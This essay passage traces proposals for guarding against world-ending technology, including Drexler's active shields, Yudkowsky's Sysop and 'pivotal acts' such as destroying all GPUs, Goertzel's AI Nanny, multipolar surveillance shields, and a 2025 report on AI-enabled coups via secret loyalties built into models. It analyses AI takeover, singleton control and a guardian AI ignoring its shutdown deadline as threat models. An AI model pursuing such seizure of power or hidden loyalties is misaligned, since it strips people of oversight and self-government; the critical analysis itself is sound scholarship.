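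A common argument for a friendly world is that any simple arrangement of matter that could destroy everything would already have arisen by chance. Nielsen replied that only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements have arisen by chance, while a scientist who understands the principles can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet covered in magnesium grains under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where ordinary fires never start. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to ignite the magnesium, which burns even in carbon dioxide, so the fire could spread across the planet. He had not checked the chemistry in detail. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it, but it does not show how likely this is for ours.

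Nielsen was more hopeful about surveillance than most critics, but he was less willing than Bostrom to accept the Panopticon. He suspected that there were alternatives, though he did not describe them. He proposed research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He was encouraged that large technology companies know far more about people than the East German secret police did, yet seem to have done much less harm. This is weak evidence for a global police system, because companies cannot imprison their customers. His better argument is that governments have designed most surveillance with little outside oversight, so nobody knows how much safer it could be.

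### How long leads last in 2026

Data on current AI systems can test part of the argument in *Superintelligence*. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

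These changes of leader exaggerate the turnover somewhat. A developer may stay ahead longer than any of its models, because its new model can overtake its old one, as OpenAI's o3-pro did with o3. The margins are also small. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5, a leading model of April 2026, is about ten points wide, so some changes of leader may be due to measurement error.

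Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, so the gap looks larger when measured by score. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

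These figures are good evidence that methods and resources spread quickly, as Bostrom's critics expected. The public models measured here give no company a decisive advantage. If the transition to superintelligence takes decades, leads of this length will matter little.

Short public leads are much weaker evidence against a decisive advantage if the transition is fast. In Bostrom's accelerating model, a leader that has grown a thousandfold since the crossover is about 65 times as capable as a rival seven weeks behind. The average gap between American and Chinese models is also longer than the six months that proved decisive in his one-year example. During a fast transition, the leader might stop publishing and selling its best systems, so outsiders could not measure its lead from released models. Test scores also do not show how many chips a developer has, or whether its government could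 turn the model into military power. Short public leads make a decisive advantage less likely, but the main uncertainty is how long the transition would take.

### Could a small group seize power?

A group might use AI to take over its own country even if it had no lead over foreign rivals. Coups have always needed soldiers, officials and other people who could refuse to take part. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They described three dangers. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopted. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

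Competition between developers helps mainly with the last of these, because a capability that several companies or the public also have is no longer exclusive. It does little against a president who commands the police and the army, and it would not expose a loyalty hidden in a widely used model. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length argument for reforming government, concludes that new laws alone could not control an executive branch powered by superintelligence. It calls for the institutions that oversee the executive to use AI as well. This might preserve a balance between them if the overseers' systems are as capable as the executive's and have no hidden loyalties.

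The danger also affects Bostrom's policing proposal. In his Panopticon, human officers review alarms, and people and AI watch those officers for abuse. In a note to the same paper, he imagined a ruler whose AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots had replaced human workers, as Drexler had feared in 1986. A government that replaced the Panopticon's officers with obedient AI would remove the people best placed to refuse an unlawful order.

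## How did a standing defence become a single pivotal act?

An active shield would have to keep working for as long as anyone could make a dangerous replicator. Yudkowsky at first expected something equally permanent from AI, but by 2022 he wanted an AI to carry out one very large task and stop. His messages in a January 2001 dispute on the Extropians list about whether Drexler's shields needed AI show why he thought AI had to come before any shield.

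### How intelligent should a shield be?

The dispute grew out of complaints about Freitas's paper on ecophagy. Marlow, who had not yet published his superswarm, disliked the words "ecophagy" and "biovorous", and Finney had made a similar complaint. Michael Butler, another member, replied that odd vocabulary was hardly a fundamental flaw and suggested that Marlow write something on countermeasures.

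Marlow then described Drexler's plan as handing peacekeeping to an AI with "weapons superior to all others", and Butler asked where Drexler had written that. On 13 January Marlow answered with quotations from *Engines of Creation*, including the promise that replicators and "AI systems" would give the defence overwhelming strength. He conceded that Drexler never says outright that the shield's weapons must be the best, but argued that a shield with weaker weapons would be useless. Marlow tended to imagine a single AI in charge, but was unsure whether several would be safer.

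Butler replied within twenty minutes. He pointed out that Drexler had written "systems", in the plural, and doubted that Drexler meant the million-year lead to be over the shield's targets. He suggested that the shield's superiority might come from its numbers and from being everywhere. He added that a nanocomputer need not be an AI, that an AI need not be superintelligent, and that in some cases "smart enough is possibly much safer than too smart".

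One of Marlow's own quotations supports Butler. To show how a shield differs from a weapon, Drexler described a device in orbit that detects a thousand missile launches, identifies them as an attempted first strike, and tries to destroy the missiles. If it fires only at massive flights of missiles, nobody can use it for a blockade, and its designers could even make it unable to tell one side from the other. In a passage that Marlow later reprinted with his superswarm essay, Drexler compared such a shield to a sea or a mountain range, which hinders every attacker and takes no orders from "anyone's generals".

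A fairly simple program could follow that rule, because a thousand rockets are easy to spot. A shield against replicators would need better judgement, because a disguised replicator in a forest is hard to spot. It would still need only enough judgement to recognise weapons, which is much less than the general intelligence Marlow feared. Butler's answer is therefore the better reading of Drexler, but it leaves open whether a merely "smart enough" shield could cope with weapons that a superintelligence had designed.

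### Why Yudkowsky wanted AI first

When Marlow objected to creating something smarter than people and giving it all the weapons, Yudkowsky replied that this was a brighter idea than giving the weapons to a human. He argued that humanity would have to face superhuman intelligence eventually, whether before or after nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would face two risks, because a successful active shield "can't build a Friendly AI", his term for an AI with reliably benevolent goals. If AI came first, they would face only one, since a Friendly AI could help with nanotechnology.

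Let *n* be the chance of surviving nanotechnology without help from AI, and *a* the chance that the first superintelligence is friendly. The chance of surviving both is *n* × *a* if nanotechnology comes first and close to *a* if AI does. But *a* may depend on how much time the builders have. If *n* is one half, AI should come first unless hurrying would cut *a* by more than half. Yudkowsky did not expect delay to help, because nanotechnology would provide computers powerful enough for anybody to create an AI by brute force, without understanding how to make it safe.

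On 13 January Yudkowsky put humanity's prospects in a formula:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders succeed)

If each of the three is 80 percent, the product is about 51 percent. The formula contains no term for a working shield, so it puts humanity's chance at zero if nanotechnology arrives first. Yudkowsky explained that offensive technology had outpaced defensive technology since the invention of the intercontinental missile. He expected nanotechnology to widen the gap and remove everything that had so far prevented nuclear war, and he saw no way of developing it "that doesn't end in a short war". These are good reasons to worry, but they do not justify a probability of zero. The year before, Freitas had calculated that a prepared defence could stop several kinds of attack, and Yudkowsky had commented on the draft.

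He also rejected Marlow's suggestion that several AIs might be safer than one. He believed that people abuse power because their ancestors evolved to win power struggles, and that an AI's trustworthiness would not depend on how much power it had or whether it had equals. This addresses the fear that an AI would become corrupt, but not the case for redundancy. Drexler had recommended several different designs because any one of them might contain a mistake, and that is still true of an AI without ambition.

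In the same message Yudkowsky recalled that as a child he had expected to become a physicist like his father, or "maybe work on nanotechnology", and wrote that he now worked on AI because he believed it was the only path to survival. The danger Drexler had publicised also set his timetable. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He aimed to build a self-improving AI before nanotechnology arrived, by 2010 or preferably 2005. His goal was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He named Lenat's Eurisko, which Drexler had used as a model for designing shields, as the best existing example of the kind of AI he wanted.

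In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he admitted that even after he had accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he still believed superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. These statements show that nanotechnology influenced his choice of work and his sense of urgency, but he does not say in any of them that active shields gave him the idea of a protective AI.

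### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called that protective AI the "Sysop", after the system operator who runs a computer network. *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a blog post by someone who remembers being there, describes him presenting the idea to five listeners at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. If the memory is accurate, one of the first audiences for the Sysop came from Drexler's organisation.

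Yudkowsky (2001) gives the fullest account in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He expected the first AI well above human level to act as a "Transition Guide", and thought it would probably set up one underlying operating system for the whole solar system, and later for all of human space. People could live as they liked within it, but the system would step in if someone tried to create a mind in order to abuse it.

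He argued for this by criticising the alternative in *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as uploads in many independent communities called polises. Suppose that each new superintelligence founds a polis of its own. Most would be good, and a few would be evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one would be an aggressor and consume everybody who was not already behind an impregnable defence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI has a chance q of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first N is one equals

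(1 − q)^N

If each new AI has a 1 percent chance, q, of being unfriendly, the chance that all of them are friendly is 37 percent for a hundred AIs and less than 1 percent for five hundred. The calculation assumes that q never falls and that the earlier, friendly AIs do nothing to inspect or stop the newcomers. If they did, they would already be doing part of a Sysop's job together.

Yudkowsky's other argument applies even to shields that work perfectly. A polis with an impenetrable defence could be a "hell polis", whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds while no one outside can stop them. Drexler and Sandberg had hoped for shields that no attacker could defeat, but Yudkowsky thought a world full of them would be even worse in this respect than one where attackers usually win. However, a Sysop that can enter any polis to rescue victims can also enter a harmless one that it misjudges,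 so the argument depends on how reliable the Sysop is.

In his outline, the AI would first develop nanotechnology as quickly as it could and become the Sysop. Its machines would then sweep the Earth, and everyone could choose to upload their mind, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, or to stay behind. Yudkowsky cited *Engines of Creation* here only for the problem that people able to copy themselves at high speed could copy themselves into poverty. His solution was to require anyone creating a new citizen to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power. Active shields do not appear in the outline, but elsewhere in the document the shield had become something an AI would make. He imagined a Friendly AI that would work enthusiastically on nanotechnological "Immunity systems" and refuse to develop weapons.

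People who hated interference might never notice the Sysop. They could do anything with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into something like a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. In December 2001 the Australian writer Damien Broderick proposed calling such an AI a Custodian or a Steward, though he found the idea offensive under any name.

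Yudkowsky objected that these titles belong to human authorities. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as impartial as a law of physics, and he called it a "singleton substrate", by then using Bostrom's word. Drexler had compared his orbital shield to a mountain range for much the same reason, though Yudkowsky did not mention this. Such impartiality is easier to attribute to a mountain range than to the Sysop, because a mountain range cannot receive new instructions and has no programmers to trust. People would have to trust that the Sysop's makers had given it the right motives, before anyone had experience of such a mind.

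A member of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, also raised a practical objection. The Sysop would have to foresee some disasters early enough to warn the people involved. It could do this only by simulating the world in great detail, and physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. A representative of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had explained that the institute wanted to build a friendly mind, not a Sysop, and that such a mind would not turn itself into anything that was "not worth the risks". The critic called this tautological, and it does follow from the definition of "friendly" alone.

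Yudkowsky likewise insisted that the Sysop was a prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose. He mentioned it mainly to show that the dangers of advanced technology had at least one conceivable solution. If the AI found that one protector was unsafe, or that people would hate it too much, it would leave many civilisations independent. This makes the proposal less dogmatic than it first appears, but it also lets the AI that might become the world's single ruler decide whether there should be one.

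### A guardian with a time limit

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wanted to build general AI, preferred a less powerful guardian. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) contrasts an "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother" in its subtitle and discusses "Singularity stewardship" in one chapter. Around 2011 he turned the theme into a specific proposal, the "AI Nanny".

The Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large number of robots. Its tasks would include ending disease and scarcity, and it would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. Goertzel wanted it to be strongly inhibited from rewriting its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to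 hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

The Nanny differs from the Sysop in having a deadline. Goertzel wanted to delay the singularity until people understood it better, after which the Nanny would step down. But only its own program would make it do so, and for two centuries it would have the means to ignore that instruction. It would also have to stop every rival from building a superintelligence while being barred from becoming one itself. If a secret project succeeded anyway, the Nanny would probably lose.

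By 2008 Yudkowsky too was describing a temporary guardian. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of a debate with Hanson, he imagined a beneficial superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background, and vanishes "when it is no longer needed". He added that this was only his human guess, and that he must not program it into the AI.

### One actor, a majority or everyone

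In the same year, Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few refuse. A majority strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task.

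Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majority strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and depend on luck. He usually preferred local strategies, because he thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to achieve global political change. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a bad one requires a majority, and giving it up requires everyone. Joy's proposal to abandon the most dangerous research was therefore the kind of strategy that Yudkowsky considered unworkable.

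A majority strategy could work for AI if most AIs were friendly and able to protect people from the few that were not, and if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Laws could then require researchers to report how they made their systems safe, and society could survive occasional failures, as it survives ordinary crimes. Yudkowsky doubted the second condition, because a self-improving AI might pull far ahead before anyone else had a comparable one.

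In this chapter he worried a great deal about nanotechnologists' usual hope of developing defensive shields before offensive weapons, because a weapon tends to need much less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and countries still have no shield against a nuclear explosion and rely on the fear of retaliation. He concluded, as he had in 2001, that Friendly AI should come first. This is good evidence that he knew the shield strategy well and rejected it as a first step. It also shows that he wanted to replace it with a task that one well-funded group could finish.

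### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky later called such a task a "pivotal act". On Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, he defined pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well. By late 2021 researchers were using the word only for good events that secure a win or greatly increase the chance of one, and an editor changed the page to match.

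The definition is deliberately narrow, and Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term. Yudkowsky feared that people would defend almost any project by claiming a remote connection to the fate of the world. A researcher with a grant for AI safety might study unemployment among lorry drivers and argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but the work is one small contribution among thousands. Curing cancer does not count as pivotal either, because it would not change the danger from AI.

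Arbital explains the threshold with another deck of cards, in which the aces are superintelligences and the other cards are lesser inventions. The dealing continues until a red ace wins the game or a black ace loses it. Slowing the dealer by 1 percent changes nothing important. Raising the share of red aces from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. A card that stopped any ace from ever appearing would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. In the 2001 version, somebody had to watch the deck permanently because each new AI added to the danger for as long as the dealing went on, but in Arbital's version a single card can change the game.

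The most detailed example is an AI that cannot model human minds closely but can build with molecular nanotechnology. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as uploads at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, the fifty would do 500,000 researcher-years of work, and a single day would give each of them 27 years. They might still fail to discover how to make a superintelligence safe, but they would no longer be racing against everybody else. The reasoning closely resembles that of Drexler, who wanted his leading force to use a year's lead to do a million years of automated engineering. Arbital mentions nanotechnology several times but neither Drexler nor active shields, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the example came from his work.

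The page's other possible pivotal acts include making people much more intelligent and preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence, preferably only for a time and with acceptable damage. It lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

Yudkowsky was interested in pivotal acts mainly because they might allow a safer kind of AI. A Sysop has to understand what billions of people value, because it makes decisions about their lives for as long as it exists. An AI that performs one task and is then switched off needs to understand far less. Designers can make an AI perfectly safe by making it useless; the page's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The difficulty is finding a task large enough to end the danger but limited enough that the builders can trust the AI to do it.

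### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example was destroying the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most advanced AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in another wiki, takes an early version from his 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In that version, an AI builds "self-replicating open-air nanosystems" and uses them only to melt all GPUs.

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the example of burning GPUs in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons why he expected AI to kill everybody. He did not advocate doing it, because the nanomachines would have to find their targets in a very complicated environment, and making an AI do this safely would be needlessly difficult. He offered the example as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He expected any realistic pivotal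 act to be politically unmentionable, so he chose one he could honestly deny proposing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the idea of a pivotal act to test proposals for safe AI. He asked whether the proposed method could control an AI capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. Usually the AI in the proposal was too weak to do this, or the method would not work on a stronger one. He also claimed that there is no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. This claim covers acts that nobody has thought of, but his main evidence was that his own community had failed to find one.

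The imagined machines are much like an active shield that targets GPUs. They would have to be everywhere, tell a GPU from harmless electronics, and attack nothing else. Freitas and Marlow had struggled with the same requirements when their targets were replicators. Because the GPU-destroying machines would copy themselves outdoors, they would also break the central rule of the Foresight guidelines and become gray goo if they malfunctioned. The 2022 list does not credit Drexler's shields for the example. Yudkowsky had known about the shield debate for more than two decades by then, so some influence is plausible, but molecular nanotechnology was also the most powerful physical tool he believed possible.

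The example also shows how hard it is to replace a standing defence with a single act. Manufacturers would start replacing the chips as soon as the nanomachines had gone. If the nanomachines stayed to destroy the new chips, they would be a permanent worldwide defence against computers. A one-off attack would help only if somebody used the delay to do something that did not need repeating, such as learning to build a safe superintelligence.

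### Does a pivotal act create a ruler?

| | Duration | Target | Who controls it | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active shield | As long as anyone could make hostile replicators | Replicators | A state, a coalition or several owners | Very advanced to design it, less to run it |
| Sysop | Possibly forever | Coercion and abuse of any kind | The AI itself | A friendly superintelligence |
| AI Nanny | Up to 200 years | Dangerous technologies, including stronger AI | The AI, under fixed goals | Somewhat above human level |
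| Singleton | Possibly forever | Whatever its highest agency chooses | One highest agency | None by definition |
| Pivotal act | One action with lasting effects | In many examples, rival AI projects | Whoever directs the AI | Enough for one enormous task |

A singleton is a lasting way of organising the world, whereas a pivotal act is an event, and some pivotal acts would give nobody any authority. If a treatment made many people far more intelligent, they might solve the problem of safe AI without ruling anyone. Fifty uploaded researchers could do the same and publish the answer. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* argues against reading the term as a euphemism for taking over the world, and includes an act called "Omniscient ML Researchers" that needs no "Monolithic Control Structure". If everyone able to build a dangerous AI fully understood the danger, few would need a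 ruler to stop them.

An actor able to stop every hostile AI project by force would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. It could prevent at least one kind of threat to its own supremacy, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to prevent such threats. It would fall short of being a singleton if it used its power only against dangerous AI, left taxes and territory alone, and gave the power up afterwards, but stopping the projects would do nothing to ensure this restraint.

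### Critch's objections

The term spread quickly after 2020. Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it more popular by publishing a series of conversations in 2021. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the version he kept hearing, in which a team with a safe AI forcibly shuts down all other advanced AI projects. He used “force” to mean sabotage, threats and other violations of property or of the normal rules of public communication, even if nobody was hurt.

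Critch argued that intending to carry out a pivotal act would damage an organisation long before it had the means. Other institutions would distrust a group that planned to attack them and would refuse to cooperate. As the group grew, its members would suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the group acquired a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the system before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly. Gubrud had expected states with nanotechnology to feel the same pressure to strike first. Critch applied the argument to companies, whose rivals are also the ones they most need to exchange safety information with.

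He could accept that humanity should develop ways to disable computing hardware if an AI escaped or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, but he objected to AI developers planning this themselves. A public body could prepare such measures openly, answer for their use, and be judged by people outside it. That summer he suggested thinking of a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions each contribute part of the change.

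Defenders of the term replied that Critch was attacking only one kind of pivotal act. This is true of the definition but less so of the discussion, where destroying GPUs was the standard example. Yudkowsky's list of June 2022 contains a stronger reply. He argued that as chips and methods improve, weaker and weaker groups become able to build a fatal AI, so caution by the leaders only delays the disaster. He thought somebody had to stop everyone else, and he saw no sign that governments would. Even if Yudkowsky is right, Critch's reasons for distrusting a secretive team remain sound, because a team that acts rashly could cause the disaster it fears.

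Other critics thought it was a mistake to look for one heroic act. Complex systems, such as air travel, usually become safer through many modest improvements, none of them pivotal. Some also argued that who may build advanced AI is a political question, and that a pivotal act would settle it by technical means, without the consent of the people affected. Yudkowsky could answer that air travel became safe because investigators learned from crashes, and that nobody would survive an AI catastrophe to investigate it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether there will be survivable AI failures to learn from before a fatal one.

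The idea is also circular. An AI trusted to use nanotechnology all over the Earth would itself be extremely dangerous, so anyone who could build it safely would already have solved much of the problem it was supposed to give them time to solve. Yudkowsky knew this, and by 2022 he did not believe that anybody was close to getting an AI to do even one such task safely.

### From one act to an international ban

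Yudkowsky then turned to governments. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for armies and with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted all powerful collections of AI chips kept where inspectors could monitor them, and suggested a very low limit for unmonitored collections, perhaps eight of the best GPUs of 2024. They would also ban research that would make superintelligence easier to build. Countries that signed the ban would have to be willing to use force against a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed.

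He had once argued firmly against such measures. In the 2001 dispute he told Marlow that stopping progress would not be enough, and that people would have to move the whole world backwards and keep it there forever. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he warned that if governments outlawed AI research, the most advanced project would probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state. Drexler had used nearly the same argument against a ban on nanotechnology in 1986.

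Yudkowsky changed his mind less than it seems. In 2022 he had accepted that restraint could remove the danger if progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide, which is roughly what he and Soares now demand. His view of the alternative, building a Friendly AI, had changed. In 2001 he thought he knew how to do it, but twenty years later he thought nobody did. He had also dismissed giving up a technology as hopeless because it required everyone to cooperate. But a ban with military enforcement only requires enough powerful countries to agree that they can compel the rest, as in Bostrom's 2002 plan for assemblers.

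A ban on superintelligence would also be easier to verify than a ban on nanotechnology as Drexler imagined it, with replicators made from common elements in a small laboratory. In the 2020s, the most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, and large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could monitor these sites, as they do those that handle uranium.

The advantage may not last, because better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If progress halved the computing power needed every year, then after ten years eight chips could do what had once taken about 8,000. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method, and satellites can't detect that work. Inspectors would probably have to keep lowering the limit and watching more people for as long as the ban lasted. Unless someone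 used the time to find a safe way forward, the single act would become a standing defence again.

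## Can many powers share the defence?

In 1986 Drexler proposed that a coalition of democracies should run a standing defence, and Yudkowsky at first proposed that an AI should. Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson wanted to avoid a single guardian. In *Gaming the Future*, written for the Foresight Institute, they proposed "multipolar active shields", a set of defences whose separate owners would guard against dangerous technology and against one another. They describe the idea mainly in the seventh chapter, *Defend Against Physical Threats*. They cite *Engines of Creation* for the term "active shield", and Peterson founded the institute with Drexler, so their proposal certainly draws on his.

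### Why they distrusted a single guardian

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson started from the danger of mass destruction by individuals or small groups, which Bostrom calls Type 1 and they call "small kills all". They thought people might soon be able to print deadly proteins at home, and might one day separate uranium with a desktop nanofactory as easily as they now use a 3D printer. Among seven billion people, at least one would probably want to destroy civilisation.

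A world government could try to prevent this by watching everyone who handles the technology. The authors replied that such a government would also be made up of individuals, and its weapons would let a malicious one do far more harm. Its power would attract the people who most wanted it. If decent people obtained that power instead, others could threaten or blackmail them. The authors also borrowed Hanson's argument that a world with one government has a single point of failure, so if that government destroyed itself, everyone could die with it.

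Hanson's argument works only if the other powers survive when one fails. Suppose each of ten powers has an independent 1 percent chance of failing catastrophically. If one failure kills everyone, having ten powers instead of one raises the risk from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. If the remaining powers can contain the damage, everyone dies only when all ten fail together, and the risk almost vanishes. Today's nuclear powers are closer to the case where one failure kills everyone. Dividing power makes the world safer only once the shields work well enough to contain a failure.

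The most convincing reason given is that even a peaceful attempt to form a world government could start the war it was meant to prevent. Several countries already have nuclear weapons, and one that saw a world government forming against its will might attack while it still could.

### Shields that watch one another

In the authors' design, sensors record how people use dangerous technologies and encrypt the records. The owners agree beforehand on what counts as a sign of an attack. Software searches the encrypted records for those signs and reveals a record only if it finds one. The authors compare this with a bomb-sniffing dog, an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The dog reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about the bag. If the software finds a forbidden activity, robots move in to stop it.

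Each owner's sensors also watch the other owners' machines. If one part of the shield uses force without justification, the rest combine to shut it down. The parts are meant to be "mutually suspicious", so that nobody has to assume any one of them is honest. The owners would publish their programs, agree on the rules, test everything in simulation, and then switch on their shields at the same time.

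Nuclear inspection is easier than monitoring with these sensors would be, because hardly anyone has a private reason to trade in uranium. Inspectors can look for it without learning much about ordinary lives. But a weapon made of molecular machines could come from a small laboratory whose equipment also makes harmless things. The paper concludes that even homes might not remain private, and says people should be "aghast" at the surveillance its plan requires.

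They hoped that cryptography would make it tolerable. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so software could search a recording for a wanted face and report only whether it had found one. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, so a shield's owner could show that its sensors had followed the agreed rules. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, proposes a related use of AI, in which secure systems act as trusted intermediaries for groups that cannot safely show their secrets to each other.

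The paper's historical example is ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney built at the US National Security Agency. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Engineers could therefore build some privacy into surveillance decades ago, but the people who operate a surveillance system may prefer one without such limits, which is a problem for a plan that depends on those limits.

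A leak is also harder to detect than an attack. If one owner's robots hurt somebody, the other owners can see it happen, but they may never notice that owner copying private records. To check, they would have to inspect the owner's system, which holds the information they are not supposed to see.

Sensors can also give false reports. The paper calls this the "Oracle Problem", a term from blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers check by repeating the same calculations. It looks for lessons in how a blockchain makes corruptible participants check one another. But while a computer in Brazil can repeat a calculation made in Norway, it cannot repeat a measurement made in a Norwegian basement. To check one another's readings, several rival owners would need their own sensors in the same place, so each country would have to let its rivals' machines into its territory.

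### Controlling the factories

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, put more trust in a central authority. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed controlling what nanofactories could make, so that there would be fewer weapons to find.

Their factory would be about the size of a microwave oven, with all its molecular machinery fixed inside. Before making anything, it would ask a central controller for permission and check that the design carried the controller's cryptographic signature. It would report any attempt to open it, so that police could arrest the person responsible at once. If someone cut its connection, it could permanently disable itself. The controller could also switch off every factory of one model after discovering a flaw in that model.

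Phoenix and Treder did not want these restrictions to stifle invention. Designers would work with ready-made blocks 1,000 atoms wide. The blocks would be smaller than a bacterium but too large for the molecular work needed to build a new kind of factory. A block might hold a motor or a computer, and even children could safely combine the blocks into robots. Software could approve simple designs, while human reviewers examined the dangerous ones.

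One successful cheat could be enough to defeat the scheme. Phoenix and Treder mentioned an estimate that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. With enough raw material, a single unrestricted factory could become more than 16 million in a day, and none of the copies would have to obey the controller. They knew that someone who defeated the restrictions could distribute copies, but they thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable". They pointed to smart cards, digital phones and software that prevents illegal copying. The last example is weak, because hackers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999.

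Some police force would therefore have to deal with the failures. Phoenix (2002) had already written in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* that such police would need broad powers to use force on "random people or property", because they might have to remove gray goo very quickly.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted an international body to administer molecular nanotechnology. Its *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) reports Treder's warning that governments might need twenty years to create one and that the technology might arrive sooner. Treder expected a good design to be extremely difficult and putting it into practice to be harder still, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). More than twenty years later, governments have not created such a body.

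### When one member pulls ahead

Both proposals are better at catching a small cheat than at stopping a powerful one. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson wanted every party to deploy its shield at the same moment, because a country that went first could disarm the others. But a country that feared being disarmed would have a reason to go first, and the three wrote, "We have no simple answer to this problem."

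Adding members to an alliance gives little protection against a rival that can multiply its machines. Suppose nine powers are equally strong and one secretly starts doubling its arsenal every 15 minutes, the copying time Gubrud used in 1997. It matches the other eight combined after three doublings, or 45 minutes. If there are 129 powers, it matches the other 128 after seven doublings, or an hour and three-quarters. The alliance has to notice the build-up and respond within that time, or be able to prevent factories from copying themselves so freely.

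Phoenix and Treder's restricted factories could provide that limit if every country used them. The two wanted to make the first nanofactory widely available to discourage anyone from building a different kind. A second project would be easier than the first and far more dangerous, but people who already had cheap goods would have less reason to start one. Wide access would probably satisfy companies and most citizens, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted weapons the central controller refused to approve.

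Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also relied on traditional restraints. Countries could promise to defend one another, as military allies do now, and industries that depend on foreign trade would press their governments to keep the peace. Treder (2005) had argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that trade would do less to keep the peace once nanotechnology let countries make everything from local materials, because they would no longer need each other's goods. Nuclear deterrence would weaken too, since nobody could be sure how many weapons a neighbour might produce overnight.

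If Treder is right, molecular manufacturing would weaken trade as a restraint on attack when a multipolar shield most depended on it. Trade in ideas, services and scarce land might survive, but a government planning a surprise attack could give those up more easily than imported food or energy.

### Who restrains the guardians?

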